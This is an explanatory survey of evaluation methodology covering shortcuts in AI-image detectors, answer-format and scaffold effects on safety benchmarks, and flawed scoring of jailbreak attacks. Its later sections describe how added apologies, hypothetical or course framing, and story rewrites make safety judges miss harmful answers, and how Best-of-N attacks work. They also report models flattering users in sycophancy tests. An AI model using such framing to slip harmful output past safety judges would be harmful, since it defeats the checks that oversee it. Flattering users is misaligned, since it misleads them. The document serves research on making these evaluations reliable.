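*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six datasets used to train and test detectors. In all six, most or all of the real images had gone through JPEG compression, while the generated images were PNGs. This happens easily because researchers take photographs from existing web collections and save generated images straight from the generator. A detector trained on such a dataset can get an excellent score by treating JPEG traces as proof that an image is real, if the test images have the same compression histories.

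Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors learn to treat JPEG compression as a sign that an image is real. They trained detectors on GenImage, a large benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs, mostly JPEGs of quality 96, with uncompressed images from eight generators. When they compressed the generated test images, the detectors called many more of them real, even at quality 95. That result alone doesn't show that the detectors relied on compression, because compressing the images might have destroyed the traces the generators left.

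They therefore ran a control on uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on Midjourney images correctly classified 80.45% of the photographs as real. That rose to 94.84% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. A loss of traces can't explain why compression made the detector classify more of the real photographs correctly.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on real images of quality 96 and generated images compressed to match. The table shows average accuracy in percent on compressed test images, across all pairs of training and test generators. A detector that called every image real would score about 50%.

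| JPEG quality of test images | Trained on the original files | Trained on files of quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91 | 67.17 |
| 80 | 50.62 | 59.37 |
| 60 | 50.58 | 55.07 |

The retrained detectors did better at every quality, so some of the original failure came from the format cue. But they were still close to chance at quality 60, so heavy compression probably also destroys useful evidence.

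Image size can also reveal which images are AI-generated, because each generator in GenImage produces images of one size, while the photographs vary. When Grommelt and colleagues matched sizes as well as compression for three generators, average accuracy across all the test generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. But matching lowered accuracy by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images were tested on images from Wukong, another generator. Both generators make 512 × 512 images, so the detectors trained without matching had probably benefited from the shared size.

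A detector's results can vary widely with the source of the real photographs. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested DIRE, a detector that compares an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. Its average AUROC was 0.997 on test sets whose real images were JPEGs from COCO or ImageNet, but 0.397 and 0.455 on sets with uncompressed photographs from two other collections. File format may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because DIRE scored only 0.534 with LSUN photographs, which are also JPEGs. The sets also contained images from different generators.

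Storing real and generated images in the same format doesn't prevent compression from affecting a test if the settings differ. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested a combination of detectors on 2,000 real and generated faces, all stored as JPEGs. The best single detector had an AUROC of 0.9961. After a reviewer asked about compression, they checked the first 250 files of each class and found that all the real files shared one quantization table and all the generated files shared another. A program could have separated those 500 files using the tables alone. Singh and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the 0.9961 comes from compression history.

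### Resizing to 512 pixels

Some detectors need no training on real and generated images, so they can't learn a dataset's format cue. Zhou and Wang (2026) audited two such methods in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* They changed one factor at a time on a fixed set of 1,500 images from GenImage (800 real photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators).

The first method passes an image through the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses and reconstructs pictures, then measures how much the result differs from the original. Generated images should be easier to reconstruct. Zhou and Wang prepared the images in two ways. "Native" preparation kept only the center of the image at its original resolution, up to 512 pixels wide. The other resized the shorter side to 512 pixels and then cropped to the center. The table gives the AUROC for each generator's 100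 images against all 800 photographs. Its image sizes are the ones Grommelt and colleagues list for GenImage.

| Generator | Image width in pixels | Native resolution | Resized to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 | 0.528 | 0.911 |
| ADM | 256 | 0.697 | 0.772 |
| GLIDE | 256 | 0.922 | 0.983 |
| VQDM | 256 | 0.664 | 0.649 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 0.840 | 0.807 |
| Wukong | 512 | 0.853 | 0.822 |
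| Midjourney | 1024 | 0.989 | 0.834 |

BigGAN went from the hardest generator to detect, barely above chance, to the second easiest. Midjourney went from the easiest to the third easiest. Each generator's AUROC is based on 100 generated images and has a 95% margin of error of up to about 0.06, so sampling error can't explain either change. The overall AUROC reflects little of this, since it rose only from 0.785 to 0.825.

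The changes roughly follow image size, probably because enlarging a small image makes it smoother and easier to reconstruct, so it looks more like a fake. Shrinking a large image packs its detail more tightly and probably has the opposite effect. If Zhou and Wang's copy of the dataset kept the original sizes, resizing did nothing to the Stable Diffusion and Wukong images, which were already 512 pixels wide. The scores for those two generators must then have fallen because the real photographs changed. Two papers that used different settings could report success and failure on BigGAN and both be accurate.

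### The comparison network and the noise level

The reconstruction method uses a neural network to judge how different two images look. When Zhou and Wang replaced AlexNet with VGG-16, the network the method's inventors used, the overall AUROC on resized images rose from 0.740 to 0.825. They point out that this gain, which came from changing one line of code, is larger than many published differences between methods. On BigGAN images at native resolution, however, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.528.

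The second method adds random noise to an image and measures how much the image's representation inside a vision model changes. The representation should change less for real images than for generated ones. At a noise level of 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the method's AUROC was 0.931 on BigGAN but 0.408, worse than chance, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At a noise level of 0.01, the AUROC was above 0.5 for all seven generators. At 0.3, it was below 0.5 for six of the seven, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it fell to 0.149.

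Zhou and Wang ruled out a labeling mistake. At a noise level of 0.05, the Stable Diffusion images did change less than the photographs, with an average similarity of 0.957 against 0.947. Someone who chose the noise level using BigGAN images could therefore deploy a detector that does worse than chance on another family of generators.

### When compression seems to help

A robustness test compresses the images and measures how much a detector's score falls. Zhou and Wang found that compression raised the score of one version of the reconstruction method. The table shows the overall AUROC for resized images. For the corrected rows, they saved every image, real or generated, as a quality-95 JPEG before applying any further compression.

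| Comparison network and files | No further compression | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, original files | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet, corrected files | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16, original files | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG-16, corrected files | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

In the first row, compression appears to make fakes easier to spot. Zhou and Wang attribute this to the photographs already being JPEGs when the generated images were not, so the first round of compression affected the two classes differently. The correction changed scores on images that were not compressed further by no more than 0.010 for any method. However, it halved the apparent benefit of compression for AlexNet, from 0.022 to 0.011, and increased the measured loss for VGG-16 from 0.049 to 0.060.

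Most of the effect comes from BigGAN. Every generator contributes 100 images, so the overall AUROC is the average of the seven generators' values. Between quality 95 and quality 50, AlexNet's AUROC for BigGAN rose from 0.879 to 0.979, which adds 0.014 to the average. That is more than the remaining rise of 0.011, so the other six generators must have become slightly harder to detect on average. Saving at quality 95 had already raised the BigGAN value substantially, from 0.812 to 0.879, while the overall AUROC stayed stable.

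Format also can't be the only cause of the unexpected rise in AUROC under compression. With the same uncorrected files at native resolution, compression lowered AlexNet's AUROC from 0.735 to 0.693. The rise appeared only after resizing, which enlarges BigGAN's small images the most. Zhou and Wang likewise attribute the effect that remains after the correction to how compression interacts with BigGAN's enlarged images.

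The audit is small, and its changes of about 0.01 deserve less weight than the large changes from resizing. It covers one benchmark with ImageNet photographs, seven older generators and two strengths of JPEG compression. It doesn't test blur, social-media processing or deliberate attempts to evade detection. It also doesn't set a cutoff, so it can't show how these choices would change a detection rate in practice.

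### How far common re-encoding goes

Saving every image in the same way takes little effort, and other researchers do it more strictly. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes converting all images to JPEG with the same code and quantization tables. This still equalizes only the last step, because a photograph that was already a JPEG has been compressed twice and a former PNG only once. Grommelt and colleagues warn that a second compression leaves its own trace, so they compressed only the generated images in their training set and chose photographs that already had the matching quality.

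Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, measured how much information survives when real and generated product photographs are resized in the same way and saved as WebP, another lossy format, at quality 80. A classifier that used only 44 hand-designed measurements of pixel patterns still reached an area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) of 0.7145, compared with about 0.254 for random guessing on that data. Some of this performance may reflect real traces of generation, but Kuturin and colleagues treat it as evidence that the common encoding weakens the format cue without removing it.

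Other corrections change the training data. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) creates fakes that closely match real images in their pixels and frequency patterns, so that compression differences can't serve as a cue. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) adds a simpler check to its main experiments, which use JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. The check retrains the detector only on PNGs and tests it on PNGs and on JPEGs at two quality levels, where performance stays high. This shows that the detector can work without a format difference between real and fake images, but the version in the main experiments may still rely on one.

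### Bias and lost evidence

A drop in accuracy after compression can mean that the detector has lost evidence, or that it treats compression itself as a sign of one class. Ricker and colleagues separate these by looking at raw scores. If C(x) is a detector's estimate of the probability that image x is AI-generated, and T(x) is the same image after a change such as compression, the score shift is

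Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

They average the shift in scores separately for real and generated images. A detector that has only lost evidence should become less sure about both, so its scores for real images rise toward 0.5, its scores for fakes fall toward 0.5, and the two averages roughly cancel. If both averages move in the same direction, the processing is biasing the detector toward one answer.

Ricker and colleagues tested their measure of compression bias on three small detectors. They trained one with JPEG compression of random quality applied to both real and generated images, one with only the real images compressed, and one with only the generated images compressed. At each compression level, the measure adds the average shifts in the detector's output for real and generated images and takes the absolute value of the sum. It then averages over the levels, giving a score from 0 to 2.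 The detector trained with both classes compressed scored 0.053, and the other two scored 1.059 and 0.876. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and records accuracy, would have given similar results for the two biased detectors, even though compression pushed one toward "real" and the other toward "fake".

They then tested six published detectors on 1,000 photographs taken from uncompressed originals and on matching images from several generators. The table shows the results for JPEG compression, averaged over qualities from 100 to 10. A negative shift is a move toward "real".

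| Detector | Shift, real images | Shift, generated images | Overall measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

(The overall measure can be well above zero even when the first two columns cancel, as with RINE, because shifts in opposite directions at different qualities don't cancel in it.)

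Accuracy alone can hide how sensitive a detector is to compression. Compression lowered AIDE's scores for real and generated images by about the same large amount, yet its average accuracy and AUROC both improved. Its average score for untouched photographs was about 0.64, so it had tended to classify real images as fake, and compression moved their scores toward the correct classification. A robustness test would have recorded an improvement, even though in use AIDE's verdict would depend heavily on how someone had saved the file.

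WebP compression shifted the scores of DRCT, RINE and SPAI more than JPEG did, and moved DRCT's toward "fake". Enlarging images raised the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI, while shrinking images lowered those of UnivFD and SPAI. Bilinear and bicubic resizing produced similar trends, though the shifts tended to be larger with bicubic. Rotation affected all six detectors and shifted the scores of real images slightly more than those of fakes. All six detectors showed some bias, although B-Free, whose designers matched its real and generated training images, was fairly steady under mild JPEG compression.

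The rule that balanced shifts mean lost evidence is incomplete, because lost evidence can also cause unbalanced shifts. A detector that looks for traces of generation might reasonably classify an image as real when it detects none. If compression destroyed those traces, the detector's scores for fakes would fall while its scores for real images stayed low, and the measure would indicate a bias unrelated to uneven training data. The separate columns help distinguish these causes. SPAI's average shifts could partly reflect lost traces, but AIDE's can't, because photographs have no traces of generation to lose.

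A second pair of datasets gave broadly similar results, with some differences between detectors. The method requires before-and-after versions of each image, so it can't measure biases in subject matter, such as when most of the fakes in a dataset are portraits.

### Whether file history is fair evidence

Re-encoding all test images the same way may remove evidence that a detector should be allowed to use. Investigators have long used compression history as evidence. *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables* (2018) cites work that uses quantization tables to identify the software that processed an image. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) finds that rounding traces can help distinguish a photograph compressed by a neural network from an AI-generated image. If forgers upload files straight from a generator, a detector that recognizes those files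 is useful, and a test that removes the compression differences will underrate it.

Kuturin and colleagues wanted to catch fake photographs in product reviews. They collected 169,751 real photographs, which the hosting service had already converted to WebP, and 16,776 generated ones saved as JPEGs. Their best detector reached a PR-AUC of 0.9999 on products it had not seen in training, but its PR-AUC fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated test images to WebP. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same converted images, which suggests that the conversion had not ruined the images, although those detectors were already weak on this data.

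The researchers' first fix was to convert only the generated training images to WebP. The new detector scored 0.9976 on converted images but caught only 24.7% of generated files in their original format, giving a typical one a 0.0004 probability of being fake. It had apparently learned to recognize the researchers' own conversion. In an experiment with three training runs per version, applying the same final conversion to both real and generated images instead raised the PR-AUC on original files from 0.680 to 0.892 for detectors that used the hand-designed pixel measurements.

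Those measurements also became more useful when both classes were converted. Adding them to the detector then raised its score from 0.857 to 0.892, whereas adding them when only the generated images were converted lowered it from 0.716 to 0.680. Re-encoding both classes the same way in training therefore did not stop the detector from using fine pixel detail, and it helped on files that the researchers had not converted.

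The objection still has some merit, since 0.892 is well below the uncorrected detector's 0.9999 on the same kind of files. But that near-perfect score depends on how the researchers collected the data. The real photographs were WebP files because the website had already processed them. Kuturin and colleagues describe the original files as what a detector would receive at upload, but that description fits the fakes better than the real photographs. A buyer's phone would often send a JPEG, so a detector that had learned to associate JPEG with fakes might reject honest customers.

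A forger can change a file's history by taking a screenshot or saving the picture again. File history is fair evidence in a test only if both the real and the generated files have the histories they would have in use. Even then, a second test with common re-encoding is needed to measure how well the detector works without that evidence. Kuturin and colleagues scored 3,000 files under eight encoding histories. For their final detector, the typical image's score moved by only 0.0001, but 33.0% of the images crossed the cutoff between "real" and "fake" under at least one history.

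## Answer format and the scoring of answers

Evaluators who change the answer format usually have to change the scoring method too, because a program can check a letter against an answer key but can't check a paragraph that way. A comparison of two formats is therefore usually also a comparison of two scoring methods.

### One question in two formats

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, consists of questions about short passages that could prompt a stereotyped answer. Here is an invented example: "Robert and Margaret were both at the repair shop with a laptop. Who was having trouble with the computer?" The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. Other BBQ passages do contain the answer, so a model that always declines to choose gets those questions wrong.

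The item ends there if it is posed as an open question, and the model can write any answer. The multiple-choice version adds the options "(A) Robert (B) Not answerable (C) Margaret" and requires a one-letter answer.

Multiple-choice options show the model the correct answer, which it would otherwise have to think of. They also show it a stereotyped answer, and they let it work by elimination or guess with a one-in-three chance of being right. In an open answer, the model can say that the passage is unclear and then speculate about Margaret anyway, which it can't do by choosing a single letter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites work in which reordering the options changed accuracy by between 13% and 75%.

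Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both formats. The table gives the share of good answers in percent. (The differences come from unrounded rates.)

| Benchmark | A good answer | Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Doesn't side with the user's stated opinion | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids a common misconception | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
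| BBQ | Correct, without relying on a stereotype | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | Correct | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Correct | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The open format gave higher scores on the three safety benchmarks. On MMLU, which Gringras included as a measure of capability, all five models scored 7 to 11 points lower without options, partly because three of the questions still referred to the missing options. Without those three, the gap in ordinary single calls falls from 8.8 points to 6.0. The result for facts about AI rests on ten questions and has a margin of about 15 points either way, so it is very weak evidence.

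On BBQ, most of the gap between formats came from the 28 questions whose passages contain the answer, where accuracy rose from 91.1% in multiple choice to 99.3% in the open format. This suggests that the freedom to hedge in an open answer isn't the main explanation. The "not answerable" option may lead a cautious model to choose it when it would otherwise have found the answer in the passage, but the experiment doesn't test this. The open format also separated the models less, with all five scoring between 97.5% and 100%, compared with 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice.

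On sycophancy, the format changed which model ranked first. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1%. In the open format, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Opus scored 75.0%.

These gaps do not isolate the effect of format, because the two formats were also scored differently. A program extracted the letter from each multiple-choice answer and compared it with a key, whereas Gemini 3 Flash judged the open answers, with separate instructions for each benchmark. If Gemini was lenient on sycophancy, its leniency accounts for some of the 19.6-point gap. A model audited 30 open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but that audit did not cover sycophancy, where the gap is largest, and no person re-scored the open answers. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between whole protocols, not as changes in how safe the models are. Having Gemini score the multiple-choice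 answers too would show how much of each gap comes from the scorer.

### How a scaffold lost the options

The format experiment followed up on a larger one, in which Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks (BBQ, TruthfulQA, sycophancy, and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench), producing 60,112 scored evaluations. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are software that calls the model several times and combines the results.

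Two of the three scaffolds had little effect on average. One let the model reason in a loop with simple tools, and the other added a critic that reviewed the first answer. Each lowered the pooled share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the share from 75.9% to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

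Map-reduce would handle the question about Robert and Margaret like this:

1. A first call receives the whole question, with its options, and splits it into sub-questions. One might be "Who is more likely to need help with a laptop?"
2. Separate worker calls each answer one sub-question. They don't see the original question, and unless the first call happened to copy the options across, they don't see those either.
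3. A final call receives the original question and options along with the workers' answers, and picks a letter.

Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs. Option markers appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. A worker whose input omits the "not answerable" option may name someone, and that name is then part of the input to the final call, which chooses the answer. On BBQ questions with no answer in the passage, DeepSeek V3.2 picked the biased option 2.7% of the time when asked directly and 28.9% under map-reduce.

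Gringras tested whether the missing options were the cause by adding them to every worker's prompt for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
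| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered nearly all of Opus's loss and none of Llama's. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may have come from that instruction.

In the format experiment, removing the options raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce lowered scores most, so the difficulty of open questions is not a good explanation for map-reduce's poor results. The results probably differ because the format experiment always gave the model the full question, while the map-reduce workers answered fragments of it and the final call had to turn their answers back into a letter.

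The 7.3-point average also combines very different results. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points and BBQ scores by about 8, left sycophancy almost unchanged (+0.4), and raised scores on the XSTest and OR-Bench mix by 8.4. A study with more refusal questions and fewer factual ones could have reported no average decline.

Even the 0.4 on sycophancy is an average of large changes in opposite directions. On the same questions, Opus 4.6 gave independent answers 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% under map-reduce, a fall of 16.8 points. Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, an increase of 18.8 points.

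Gringras offers a possible reason. The sycophancy questions describe the user, including the user's views, and the first call sometimes copied those views into the sub-questions. It did so for 50.4% of the questions with Opus and 25.8% with Llama. When the views were left out, the workers couldn't see them and so couldn't flatter the user by agreeing. Llama answered independently 35.8% of the time in those cases, against 12.4% when the views were included. This correlation was found after the fact, though, and the questions where the views were copied may differ in other ways.

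Gringras wrote these scaffolds for the study, and commercial ones may behave differently. In a test of one model on 50 BBQ questions, the score fell 4 points with a LangChain map-reduce chain that passed the original question to its workers, and 28 points with Gringras's version. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding that model reduces the pooled drop to 5.6 points.

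### Finding the letter

Gringras scored about four fifths of the main study by using a fixed rule to extract an answer letter from each reply. Such a rule scores the same reply the same way every time, but it can extract the wrong letter when a model replies with more than a single letter.

Llama 4 tends to write out its reasoning and mention several options before settling on one. In one BBQ condition, its measured accuracy rose from 76.7% to 93.0% after Gringras adopted a rule that takes the last valid letter in the response as the answer.

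A bug in a side test of commercial agent frameworks had a larger effect. When the extraction program found no clearly marked answer, it searched for any standalone capital letter, and it took the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as the answer. One framework produced long answers and the other produced single letters, so the bug widened the gap between their scores to 48 points. Fixing it cut the gap to 15 points.

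In the same test, the loading program left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. No model chose "unknown", which at first looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and answers. Re-running the statistics under different assumptions had not revealed the extraction bug.

Some answers to multiple-choice questions contain no usable letter. The evaluator can leave them out or count them as unsafe, on the grounds that a real product would have failed too. With Opus under map-reduce, 5.7% of the answers were unusable, and the scaffold's effect was −14.7 points if they were counted as unsafe and −10.7 if they were left out. For Gemini 3 Pro with the tool-using scaffold, leaving them out changed the sign of the effect, from −1.6 to +0.6.

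### Keyword lists

A keyword scorer only looks for refusal phrases, so it counts confused, evasive and useless answers as successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged harmful requests many times and counted a request as successful if any of its answers was scored as a success. The success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when they used a judge model, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

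Gringras scored 11,622 answers to XSTest and OR-Bench requests both ways, having relied on keywords in an earlier version of the study. The two methods agreed poorly. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.35. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings:

- DeepSeek seemed to become 14.2 points softer on borderline requests. With the judge, the change was 3.6 points in the other direction.
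- A 28.6-point collapse in agreement disappeared completely.
- The share of worker calls that seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- A division of the models into three distinct safety types held up only for clear-cut requests.

Only the reduction in false refusals from map-reduce stayed nearly the same, at 13.7 points instead of 15.3. Gringras's explanation is that scaffolds produce long passages of reasoning, which a keyword scorer misclassifies as partial compliance.

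The judge's verdicts can also be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, the main judge, gave the same verdict as Opus 4.6 on 94.7% of 3,451 records. But GPT-5.2 agreed with Gemini only moderately (a kappa of 0.49) on a small sample of these answers, and the study has no human labels for them. The judge's figures are still more believable, since its verdicts are at least based on what the answer says.

Keyword rules are also harder to describe accurately than they seem. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) included a keyword scorer that is described as marking any answer with a refusal phrase as safe. Yet when "Here is the information you asked for." was added before 287 refusals, the scorer marked all of them as unsafe, even though the refusals were still there. If it checked only the opening words, it should also have marked harmful answers as safe when they began with an apology. It never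 did, so the actual rule must differ from the published description.

### Judges and human labels

Judges do fairly well on ordinary answers. Zhou and colleagues took 600 answers from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks and responses, that a classifier had already labeled. Two people checked 145 of them, mostly cases that some scorer had found difficult, and agreed with the classifier's label on 133 (91.7%). Of the 300 answers labeled harmful, GPT-4o-mini classified 291 as harmful and Meta's Llama Guard 4 classified 277. Results in the wider literature are more divided. According to the review in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges can be reliable on instruction-following and mathematical reasoning but do worse on toxicity and safety.

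*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that researchers validate judges on answers that differ from the ones the judges later score. Attacks can produce garbled or rambling text unlike anything in a judge's validation set. A judge validated on one model's answers may also score another model's answers incorrectly, and subtle propaganda is probably harder to recognize than explicit violence.

The study ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. It then compared four judges with those labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests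 nearly all of them were wrong.

This result is less general than the paper's title suggests, because people labeled only the answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out most plain refusals, which any judge should get right. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong groups.) A judge can agree well with people in a validation study and still be close to useless on the answers that decide whether an attack worked. For example, if 900 of 1,000 answers are plain refusals, and a judge classifies 98% of those correctly but only 55% of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 93.7%.

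False positives from the judge most inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request and succeeds if the judge labels even one answer harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and its errors are independent, 1,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

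That correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low. The study also suggests collecting several flagged answers per request before declaring success, which needs no new human labels.

### Style, instructions and length

*A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't show which feature of an answer misled the judges. Other studies change one feature at a time. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote answers in different styles. When it turned them into stories, the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench judge missed rose by 24 percentage points. The increase was 20 points for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard, while human verdicts hardly changed. Bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate.

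Rewriting an answer can lose some of its content, so Zhou and colleagues left each answer unchanged and added a fixed sentence or two before or after it. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but two judges had clear weaknesses. Adding an apology and a remark about speaking hypothetically before a harmful answer changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Adding a claim that the answer was for a university course changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts. No addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is less than its verdicts varied when it scored the same answer repeatedly.

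An apology arguably changes what the message says as well as its style. Additions that affected only the tone, such as a disclaimer, changed about 2% of verdicts for the two weak judges and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. Style alone is therefore probably a small problem for most judges, unless the model or attack under test happens to produce the one phrase that misleads a particular judge.

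The judge's instructions matter at least as much. With the same model and the same answers, a shorter prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing cut the 19.9% to 1.7%. The longer prompt had already warned it about answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and found that rewording the judge's request lowered agreement below each judge's agreement with itself on all four tasks.

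Deliberately changing the standard has a much larger effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), switching from strict to lenient instructions changed 32.0% to 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of the changes went from unsafe to safe. The judges were following instructions correctly, but two teams that used the same judge with different rubrics would get very different attack success rates from identical answers.

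Judges can also apply different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a Claude Haiku judge that labeled most answers in one category unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give that sort of advice in regulated fields at all. The other judges didn't apply this standard. More human labels won't settle such a disagreement until someone decides what the test should measure.

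*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by length and found that judges were less accurate on longer answers in some datasets but not in others. The datasets cover topics such as writing quality and medical insight, so the pattern might differ for safety verdicts.

### Answers that stop short or fall apart

A length limit can cut off the part of an answer that should determine its score. Suppose a model responds to the bank password request with three paragraphs about the dangers of fraud and then writes the text message. If generation stops after 150 tokens, the judge receives only the warnings. If the answer instead begins "Sure, here is a message that will work" and stops there, the judge might record a success although the model never wrote the message.

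Truncated answers are common in published data. About 60% of the JailbreakBench answers that Zhou and colleagues used end mid-sentence. Their comparison remains valid because both versions of each answer stop at the same point. For a test on answers cut at 150 tokens, *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) gave a judge of answer quality special instructions not to treat a missing ending as a defect.

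*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes a simple check. Let r be the share of answers that hit the limit, and Δ the difference in pass rate between those answers and the rest. The effect of truncation on the average is then estimated as

r × |Δ|

If 10% of answers hit the limit and their pass rate is 30 percentage points lower, the estimate is 3 points. In the paper's data, only one combination of model and category exceeded the threshold for concern. Its estimate was 10 points because the model got stuck producing endless accent marks, which a higher limit wouldn't have fixed.

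This estimate isn't an upper bound, although the paper calls it one. If long answers are more often harmful and truncation hides the harm, the truncated answers could pass at the same rate as the rest. Δ would then be zero even though the judge had scored many of them wrongly. A direct test would have one judge score the same answers both in full and truncated, but none of these studies includes one.

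The judge's output can also be cut off, but this seems to be a minor problem. In *ADVERSA* (2026), it happened in 2 of about 336 calls and changed no verdict on whether an attack had succeeded.

Broken answers can greatly inflate the measured rate of unsafe answers. Wolf and colleagues found that some of their fine-tuned models occasionally produced broken text, such as one word repeated over and over. Llama Guard labeled 73% of these answers unsafe, although they contained nothing harmful, compared with 16% of the other answers. For one version of Llama-3.2-3B, 24% of answers to harmful requests were broken. Without any attack, this model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 19.0% to 0.5% when the researchers stopped counting broken answers as unsafe. Most of their other results hardly changed.

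The same token limit can cut off some models' answers more often than others'. Gringras had planned to allow 2,048 tokens for answers produced through scaffolds, but a configuration error kept the limit at 1,024. Among the XSTest and OR-Bench answers with detailed logs, the final call used at least 1,000 tokens in 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers and under 2% of GPT-5.2's. Many of the Gemini answers sent to the judge may therefore have been incomplete, while nearly all of GPT-5.2's had room to finish.

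## Why safety results fail to replicate

In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same model the same math test and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which ran the exercise as a trial of joint testing, published the difference and its cause.

Teams from the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. All three asked the model to reason step by step and showed it eight worked examples first. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, but the US team measured an accuracy of 96.4% and the Singapore team measured 89.9%. The UK team measured 94.8%.

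The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found differences in the software that extracted final answers and in the number of tokens the model could use for reasoning. After they aligned these, Singapore's share of wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, for a score of 96.2%, so more than 60% of the mistakes it had first recorded came from the set-up rather than the model's math. A gap of 1.6 points remained between the US and UK scores, which is at the edge of what chance would produce. The UK team used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

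The institutes also got different results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. This time they had varied the prompts on purpose, so debugging could not reconcile the scores. The UK team gave basic instructions without examples and got an F1 score of 73.3%. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5%. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time tuning its prompt for this test, and got 82.7%.

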